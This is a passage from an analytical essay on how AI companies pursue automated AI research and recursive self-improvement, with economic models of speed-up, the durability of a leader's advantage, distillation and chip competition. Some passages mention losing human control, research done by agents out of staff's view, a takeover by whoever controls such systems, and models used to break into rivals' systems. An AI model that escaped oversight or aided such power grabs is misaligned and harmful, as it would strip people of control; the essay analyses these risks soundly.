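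Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, made the strongest claim of the three. In a Financial Times interview published on 30 November, he credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. He also said that people would keep overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

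Unlike Brin's remarks, this is a claim about cause and effect, and it differs from the explanation Google had given for Argon a few weeks earlier. Google had released three more models by then (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), and AI may have contributed more to those than to Argon. But better models alone don't show that it did, because a company that buys many more chips would also expect its models to improve. Alphabet was due to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects.

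Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero". Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he also said DeepMind's guiding ambition was still artificial general intelligence, though he accepted that nobody has a definition everyone agrees on. He presents self-improvement as a way for Google to reach its main goal faster, whereas Pachocki considers the automated researcher OpenAI's most urgent goal.

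### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" for Grok, xAI's model. He said that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. Full automation might come by the end of 2026, he said, "but not later" than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Musk's prediction is bolder than OpenAI's target. Even his later date, the end of 2027, is three months before OpenAI's deadline, and he was talking about full automation, whereas OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision. But he was much less specific than OpenAI, which published a definition of its research intern and some measurements, however favourable to itself. Musk gave no test that would show whether xAI had succeeded, and his claim that each model builds the next is already true in Thickstun's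 loose sense.

It is also unclear whether Musk was setting a goal or making a forecast. The newspaper calls full automation a "target", but in the quoted remarks he only gives a time by which he expects it. The difference may not matter much in practice, since he runs the company and expressed no reservations in those remarks. Still, his statement is weaker evidence of a company commitment than OpenAI's.

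Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement slow for now but undeniable, and he set no deadline for automating Meta's research. In his interview with Pichai, Kantrowitz suggested that Meta had since built its Muse assistant with good models instead of the best ones. If that is right, Meta has put less weight than Google on the advantage Pichai described, that the best models are better at developing their successors.

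Microsoft has talked more about limits than about automation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says the company is working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI in the service of people. In a 2025 essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and proposed AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits".

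Suleyman's goal describes the kind of AI Microsoft wants to end up with, but not how the company will build it. A closely supervised system that only ran experiments on new training methods could stay within his limits and still do much of the work of AI research. Full recursive self-improvement would be much harder to reconcile with those limits, because it requires the autonomy he rejects.

### Which companies share OpenAI's goal?

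xAI comes closest to OpenAI in expecting automated research by a particular date. In one respect it goes further, since OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that rapid recursive self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

Google is also aiming to automate AI research but has not set a date. It is actively pursuing this goal, having put someone in charge of self-improvement and told investors to expect faster progress from it, so the lack of a deadline is not much evidence of how hard it is trying. But Google's progress is harder to judge without a deadline it could miss.

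Anthropic describes a trend toward automated AI research that it is helping to create. It expects AI to do much of the company's research, and treats full recursive self-improvement as a possibility that people should prepare for. Zuckerberg's letter reported only early signs of such a trend at Meta, and Suleyman's essay was about a different goal.

Employees can be bolder than their companies in forecasting recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, Gladstone AI, an AI company, interviewed researchers for a report, most of them from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to 凤凰网, most thought that recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, or sooner if governments did not intervene. They probably meant the strict sense, since it had already begun in the loose sense. If so, they expected it by October 2027 at the latest, although Pichai said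 in the same month that Google was still far from the end state. These are personal forecasts, and none of the three companies has adopted them as a deadline.

The table gives the main statements, with OpenAI's for comparison. Words in quotation marks are direct quotations, and the rest are paraphrases.

| Company and speaker | Date | Wording | Class | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | October 2025 | "a legitimate AI researcher" | Goal | March 2028 |
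| Anthropic | June 2026 | "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves" | Present practice | None |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Full self-improvement is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Forecast and warning | None ("20XX?") |
| Google (Brin) | Reported August 2026 | Google's models must become the main developers of code | Goal | None |
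| Google (Brin) | October 2026 | Researchers and models are building the next version together | Present practice | None |
| Google (Argon safety report) | October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research | Present practice | None |
| Google (Pichai) | October 2026 | "pretty far from the end state of RSI" | Present practice | None |
| Google (Pichai) | 28 October 2026 | "continued acceleration because of RSI" | Forecast | Next twelve months |
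| Google DeepMind (Kavukcuoglu) | 30 November 2026 | Self-improvement is behind the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities | Present practice | None |
| xAI (Musk) | March 2026 | Full automation perhaps by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027 | Forecast | 2027 |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | July 2025 | Glimpses of AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now | Present practice | None |
| Microsoft (Suleyman) | 2025 | AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" | Goal, but not for automated research | None |

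## How could automating research first widen a company's lead?

Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". The reasoning is that a company with automated researchers would improve its models faster, so a rival without them would fall further behind every month. A simple model supports this. In it, the first company to automate ends up with much better AI models than its rival, although the rival may be no more months behind than before. Research keeps accelerating on its own only under a stricter condition, which the most detailed recent estimate suggests was not met in 2026.

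### Why automate research before other work?

Pachocki compares the present focus with a decision OpenAI made around 2017. The company had concluded that progress in AI came mainly from more computing power, so it sought far more than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it. Then, too, OpenAI believed this was the only way to be at the frontier. Pachocki now calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". With automated researchers, a company could use more chips to enlarge its research staff as well as its models.

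This motive is defensive, because Pachocki writes about remaining at the frontier, not about building a lead that rivals can't close. But a company has the same reason to automate whether it fears falling behind or hopes to pull ahead. Pachocki also writes that greatly accelerating research may not be the right choice for the field as a whole.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, without AI having to automate every other job. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so an AI system could do it without a robot body or a physical laboratory. A company could also run a huge number of copies at once. Aschenbrenner thought these copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

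A company that automates AI research can sell the system and also use it to build its next model sooner. Automating another job, such as accounting, would give the company a product to sell but would not speed up work on its next model.

### How much faster would research go?

Research takes labour, from people or agents, and research compute for the experiments. A common way to model this is to multiply the two inputs, each raised to a power:

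speed of progress = labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

The exponent of 0.5 means research speed grows with the square root of each input. If a company had nine times as much labour and the same chips, its research would go three times as fast. To go ten times as fast with the same chips, it would need a hundred times the labour. If it had nine times the labour and nine times the chips, its research would go nine times as fast.

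The value of 0.5 is an illustration. It should be below 1, partly because all the agents share the same chips and partly because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Ten people usually achieve less in one month than one person does in ten months. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect this second problem to be smaller for AI systems, because copies of one system can coordinate more easily than people can.

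Nine times the labour is a modest assumption for a company that has fully automated its research. Eth and Davidson expect that such a company could soon run automated researchers that outnumber the leading human ones by several orders of magnitude.

A threefold speed-up would still be large. In a 2025 forecasting study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. These figures come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists.

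### Two companies six months apart

Suppose two companies improve their models at the same rate, and the follower is six months behind the leader. At month 0, the leader's models become good enough to automate its research, and from then on it improves them three times as fast. The follower automates its research when its own models reach the same level, six months later.

The table measures capability in months of progress at the old rate, starting from the level at which a company can automate.

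| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 12 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 6 months |
| 9 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 6 months |
| 12 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 6 months |

The capability gap triples, from 6 to 18 months of progress at the old rate, and stops growing once the follower has also automated its research. But the follower stays six months behind in calendar time. The leader reaches level 18 at month 6 and the follower at month 12.

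This happens because each company's speed depends only on its own level. At month 6 the follower is where the leader was at month 0, so it makes the same progress six months later. The follower would stay six months behind under any rule that sets a company's speed by its own level, even if research kept accelerating. If research tripled in speed again at level 18, for example, the leader would be at level 72 by month 12 and the follower at level 18, a gap of 54 levels.

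Customers who compare two models on the same day see the capability gap. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill between companies could become a large difference in capabilities and power. The calendar lag matters more to a leader that wants to stop and check whether its models are safe. In this example, the leader could pause for six months before the follower caught up, which is no longer than it could have before automating.

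If the follower never automates, however, it reaches level 36 at month 42, 30 months after the leader, and keeps falling further behind. Pachocki wants OpenAI to avoid this situation.

A real company's progress depends on more than its own level. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates inside AI companies. If the leader also took customers from the follower, the follower would have less to spend on research and the calendar lag could grow. The lag could also shrink if the follower copied the leader's discoveries.

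### When would research keep accelerating?

A threefold speed-up raises the pace of research only once. For research to keep getting faster, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest improvements tend to come first.

Eth and Davidson use an imaginary company with a fixed number of chips to show how either outcome could happen. At first, the chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company has learned enough to run its researchers twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two.

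If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish them in one and a half months, and every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Improvements still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but in reality progress would slow at some point as it approached physical limits.

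Eth and Davidson use the return to research, r, to mean the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also covers a company that has automated only part of its research. They ask when progress would speed up even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. In simpler notation than theirs, it requires

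r × a × b > 1

Here r is again the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. (If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half as much computation.) The symbol a is the percentage by which research effort rises if models become 1% more capable, and b is the percentage by which models become more capable if algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

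The formula describes one round of the feedback loop. A 1% gain in efficiency makes the models b% more capable. This adds a × b% to research effort, which adds r × a × b% to efficiency. If this new gain is larger than the original 1%, each gain leads to a larger one. Eth and Davidson measure software by how much research the AI systems can do, so in their fully automated company a × b is 1 and the outcome depends only on r.

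This is the condition that Good's 1965 argument leaves out.

### Forethought's estimates

Nobody can measure r in a fully automated company yet, but researchers can compare past progress in software with past growth in human research. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, most of them by Epoch AI, from several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
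| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field. The plausible range for that estimate is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there, progress could fizzle out. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of people who published papers, which ignores how good or how well equipped they were. The figure for algorithms in general comes from roughly dividing one growth rate by another, and Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on it.

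They then raise their estimate, because these figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. But computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover, and some of the progress probably came from running experiments on more chips, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed number of chips.

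Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating if a company fully automated its research, bought no more hardware and met no social or political resistance.

Suppose the first doubling of software takes one month. The next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3, and 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7. Even in the slower case, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress when they wrote, including hardware growth. A company could therefore gain a lot from automating first even if its research never entered a self-sustaining acceleration.

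### Was the feedback strong enough in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues applied their formula to current AI companies. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and estimated from past models that b is about 6.5 on their scale. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if a is above about 0.15.

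A model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

The observed gain was lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely too high. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

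This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which covers only pre-training. They also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for the whole training process. If research effort still tripled each year, the tenfold estimate would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even the average gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold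 in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

In July, METR (2026) published a note in which two of the economists discussed the paper. They called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### Would a shortage of chips hold research back?

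Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models.

An exponent of 0.5 implies that extra labour partly makes up for a lack of chips, but it might not do so at all. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments at a time and enough staff to run them. If it adds agents until it has nine times the labour, it can plan 900 experiments but still run only 100 at a time. Its research would speed up only if the agents chose or designed those 100 better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a study that tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

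Eth and Davidson reply that agents could get more out of each experiment by finding bugs before it starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear and comparing the outcome with every earlier one. Agents could also learn from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. As algorithms become more efficient, an experiment of a given size needs fewer chips, so a company could run more experiments on the hardware it already has.

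This last reply holds only if small experiments remain informative. If the best models keep growing, tests on small models may reveal little about them, so the experiments would have to grow too. Pachocki, whose company is betting on automated research, writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute".

Some evidence supports his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pre-training algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore help only on larger clusters of chips. If a company's computing power stopped growing, its agents could keep finding better algorithms that it didn't have enough chips to benefit from.

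But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large clusters because they were looking for them. Their employers had been buying more chips for years, so researchers had little reason to work on using a fixed number more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system with a fixed supply of chips might instead search for and find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

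Training also takes time. If every new generation of automated researchers needs a two-month training run, a company can produce at most six generations a year, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If every run took 90% as long as the one before, all future runs together would take 20 months, and at 75% they would take eight. Improvement would be slower, though, because the company could not use the same part of the gain to train a larger model. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

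Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two further feedback loops, in which AI helps to design better chips and to produce more of them. These loops would probably be slower than improvements in software because they depend on factories.

Because chips are scarce, automating research would probably speed it up by less than the number of agents suggests. But the first company to automate could still gain an advantage if its agents used the same number of chips somewhat better than its rivals' researchers do.

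### How much do the remaining human tasks matter?

The bottleneck in human review at Anthropic is an example of Amdahl's law, which puts a number on how far such tasks limit the overall pace. If p is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it does that share, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

To reach the threefold speed-up in the example of the two companies, AI has to take over at least two thirds of the work, even if it does that part instantly. If AI takes over 95% of the work, the speed-up can be at most 20-fold.

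Eth and Davidson point out that people would move to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 5% of their time deciding what to try next, which adds up to five full-time jobs. If AI takes over everything else, all 100 can spend all their time on those decisions, which then get 20 times as much human attention. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 in this case, and moving people to the remaining tasks is how a company would reach that limit. The limit can therefore be high long before research is fully automated.

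In practice the gain would probably be smaller. An excellent programmer may be poor at choosing research directions, and 100 people can't make one important decision 20 times as fast as five people.

The same limit applies to the parts of a model's training. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then stall. Some parts are also close to their maximum. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress until the easy improvements run out.

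METR found something similar in an experiment published in July 2026, in which agents tried to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help to pick apples but take only the low-hanging ones. Once those are gone, more robots of the same kind are not much use, but a better robot could reach higher apples.

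### Would a lead in research be a lead in everything?

The two-company example treats capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to run.

They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. It would mainly affect work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and parts of mathematics. Other skills may depend on data that is hard to collect, or on judgements that take months to prove right or wrong. The first company to automate its research could then be far ahead at optimising code but only slightly ahead at other work, such as running a customer's business. This would change if its agents discovered something more generally useful, such as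 an algorithm that lets models learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

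## How long would the first company's lead last?

Since early 2024, the best AI model has usually kept first place for only a few weeks, and models that anyone can download have reached the same level three to seven months later. But people did most of the research behind those leads. A company with automated researchers could get much further ahead in the same few months, and some of the ways rivals catch up today might stop working.

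### Anthropic's prediction of 2023

Anthropic made the strongest claim for a lasting lead in a document for investors, where it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the document and reported on it on 6 April 2023. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI, according to Future Timeline's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023), which reproduces parts of TechCrunch's article.

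Some of the money was for a model called Claude-Next. Anthropic planned to build it within 18 months for a billion dollars and expected it to be ten times as powerful as existing models, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). Anthropic called the model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", so its pitch already included the idea of AI that improves itself.

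Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take on the order of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released three weeks before TechCrunch's article, had taken about twice that. Claude-Next would therefore have needed about as much training compute as a model that a rival was already selling.

The prediction also gave investors a reason not to wait, but it is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic wrote about "companies", so it would still be right if a small group kept overtaking each other while everyone else fell behind. The "subsequent cycles" come after the 2026 models, so they have barely begun.

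### How often has the lead changed hands?

Epoch AI has tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. These were the longest leads:

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
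|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The median makes leads look shorter than they were. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one, which happens often. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini as the leading model, but OpenAI itself led for 194 days in a row. Google then led for about three weeks in spring 2025. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led again from April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI therefore led for nearly all of a 14-month period.

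Despite those 14 months, Google caught up with OpenAI, and the lead passed between them four times from November 2025 to March 2026.

Meta is a better test of whether a company outside the leading group can catch up. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 14 points below OpenAI's o3, released the same month. That gap is about a year of progress, since Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points behind the leader. Meta could pay for this with its advertising revenue, so a poorer company might not have managed it.

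The economist Brad DeLong thinks the industry is no longer "winner-take-all". In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, he cites a calculation that the top model's lead over the others on the Epoch Capabilities Index has shrunk from 26% to 6%. His conclusion fits the recent record, but the percentages mean little because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, every percentage would shrink even though the models hadn't changed.

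### How far behind are the followers?

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The best closed models are available only through their developers' services or those of their partners.

For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. By this measure, open models lagged by an average of four months. If the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one, the average is six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

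The followers do not seem to be narrowing the gap. Epoch earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

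The lag also depends on the skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

These estimates are evidence against Anthropic's prediction, since companies outside the leading group were still only months behind in late 2026. But those companies were not overtaking the leaders. The two-company example also predicts a steady lag, and there the capability gap still grows once the leader automates its research.

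### How do rivals catch up?

Researchers who change jobs know which methods worked and which failed at their old company, so their new employer can avoid repeating the failures. In 2020 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, according to Fortune, and the company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

Companies also publish their methods. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that architecture. Companies that release a model's weights share even more, because other developers can examine the model and continue training it.

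A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can use distillation to gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

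Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened their development times. China denied the accusation and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models (Kobie, *What is AI distillation?*, 2026). The countercharge has some support. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Chinese model to generate early training data (cited in Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

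It is unclear how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Anthropic and the American government both have an interest in describing Chinese progress as copying. Followers would likely trail by a steady few months whether they copied each new model or did their own research a little later.

Finally, a rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Suppose a company has ten ideas for making its model better at mathematics, only one works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, it takes five and a half months on average to find the one that works. If a competitor's new model makes it clear which two ideas to consider, the average falls to one and a half months.

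OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the full training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. DeepSeek seems to have learned from a hint, but the American agencies claim that it also used distillation to train R1, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Automated research gives rivals another way to catch up, because the leader may sell the tool behind its advantage. In a survey OpenAI published in November 2026, its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. A rival that can buy an equally good agent gets much of this benefit without building one.

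### What could stop them?

The simplest defence is secrecy. A developer can stop publishing its methods, and it can prevent distillation by not selling access to its best model, so that rivals can't collect the model's answers.

Distillation is harder to prevent once a model is on sale. Developers can block accounts that behave suspiciously, but a company doesn't need such an account if it buys records of other people's conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware reports that some foreign companies do this.

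Some developers of open models are also becoming more secretive. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the analysis firm RedMonk found these developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed.

Automation could make secrecy much more effective. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that automated research will take place "almost entirely behind closed doors", with workforces that eventually grow to hundreds of thousands of agents. Rivals can't hire these agents away. If the agents also choose the experiments and interpret the results, the company's own staff may know only a summary of the findings, and an employee who leaves would have much less to pass on.

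OpenAI has not reached this point. In October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI writes that people are still a core part of its research. Researchers who leave today therefore still know a great deal about how its models are made.

Automation would also make theft more damaging. If a company's discoveries are in its agents' records and its best researcher is an AI model stored in a file, someone who copied both would get the research and the workforce at once. A single breach could then erase the company's whole lead, even if fewer secrets leaked through its staff.

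### What could a leader keep?

Even if rivals catch up, the leader might use its time in front to gain something that lasts.

Money is the clearest example so far. Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That is 13 times the amount it had hoped in 2023 to raise over two years. But an OpenAI model led Epoch's index at the time. One of Anthropic's investors told Semafor that the company had grown much faster than expected, so investors seem to have valued sales growth more than first place in a ranking.

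While chips are scarce, a company that spends money to reserve them leaves fewer for its rivals. This could be the most durable advantage, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. But Google can buy chips with its advertising revenue whether or not it has the best model, and so far several companies have been able to expand at once.

Customers are easier to lose, because they may leave once a cheaper model is good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. According to @IT, Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's users are probably less loyal than most,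 since the service exists to make switching easy. Anthropic's revenue also grew rapidly over the same period, so a leader can clearly win customers even if it may not keep them.

A leader could also gain a security advantage. With a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a company could protect its research better than its rivals could protect theirs. The company or its government could also use the model to break into rivals' systems. No developer is publicly known to have used a better model to hold back a competitor in this way.

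### Is being first worth more than being soon after?

People who expect leads to stay short can point to the whole record since 2024. They can also argue that a capability gap matters less as models improve. Hyperdimensional describes a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computing power raises a model's reliability, first from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The first step removes nine errors per hundred tasks, but the second removes only about one, and many customers won't pay much for that. RedMonk thinks open models became good enough for practical work by July 2026 at the latest, even though closed models still scored higher.

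People who expect a decisive lead can accept all of this and reply that research has never been automated before. At the present rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag amounts to about 5 points. If automation tripled the speed of the leader's research, the same lag would amount to 14 points. At ten times the speed, it would amount to 47 points, more than the 33 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which were released three years apart.

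The number of automated researchers could also grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, estimates that once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, their total research effort would grow at least 25-fold per year. If each company's AI research effort grew 25-fold per year, a company six months ahead would have five times the AI research effort of its follower. The paper lists a takeover by whoever controls such systems as one of the dangers. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and making sure that many parties keep access to the best AI.

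But a follower four months behind could automate its research too, so the leader alone would be faster for only about four months. That is enough time to raise money and sign contracts, but not to build a chip factory. A security advantage could come sooner than a factory because it depends mostly on software, and so could a research result that the follower can't reproduce.

Automating AI research first is worth much more than doing so soon after only if automation speeds up research several times over, the leader's discoveries stay secret, and the leader gains a lasting advantage before the follower automates. None of these conditions was clearly met in 2026. Google found no significant acceleration from Argon, the research was still directed by people who could move to a competitor, and the leading companies were selling their coding agents. Under those conditions, a company that automates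 a few months after the leader should get most of the same benefits.

The size of the speed-up from automating research matters most. With a threefold speed-up, a four-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate, and Meta closed a gap of about that size in a year. With a tenfold speed-up, the same lead equals more than three years of progress, and a follower might not get the chance to catch up if the leader used that advantage to stop it from doing so.

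## How do customers and revenue compete with research for computing power?

Research and customers compete for the same chips, but over a year or more, customers can pay for much more research than they displace. This seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026, when it kept about two thirds of its computing for training, research and internal use even though it could not meet customer demand. OpenAI's budget is harder to judge because it has not published its accounts.

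### An example with 100 chips

Suppose a company has 100 chips this year and will keep them next year. A chip that runs experiments brings in no money now but may lead to a better model. A chip that serves customers earns a profit, which the company spends on extra chips for next year. Next year, the company will use half of all its chips for research.

This year, the company can use 30 chips to serve customers and 70 for research, or it can sell more and use 50 for each. The better plan depends on how many extra chips it can buy with the profit from each chip that serves customers.

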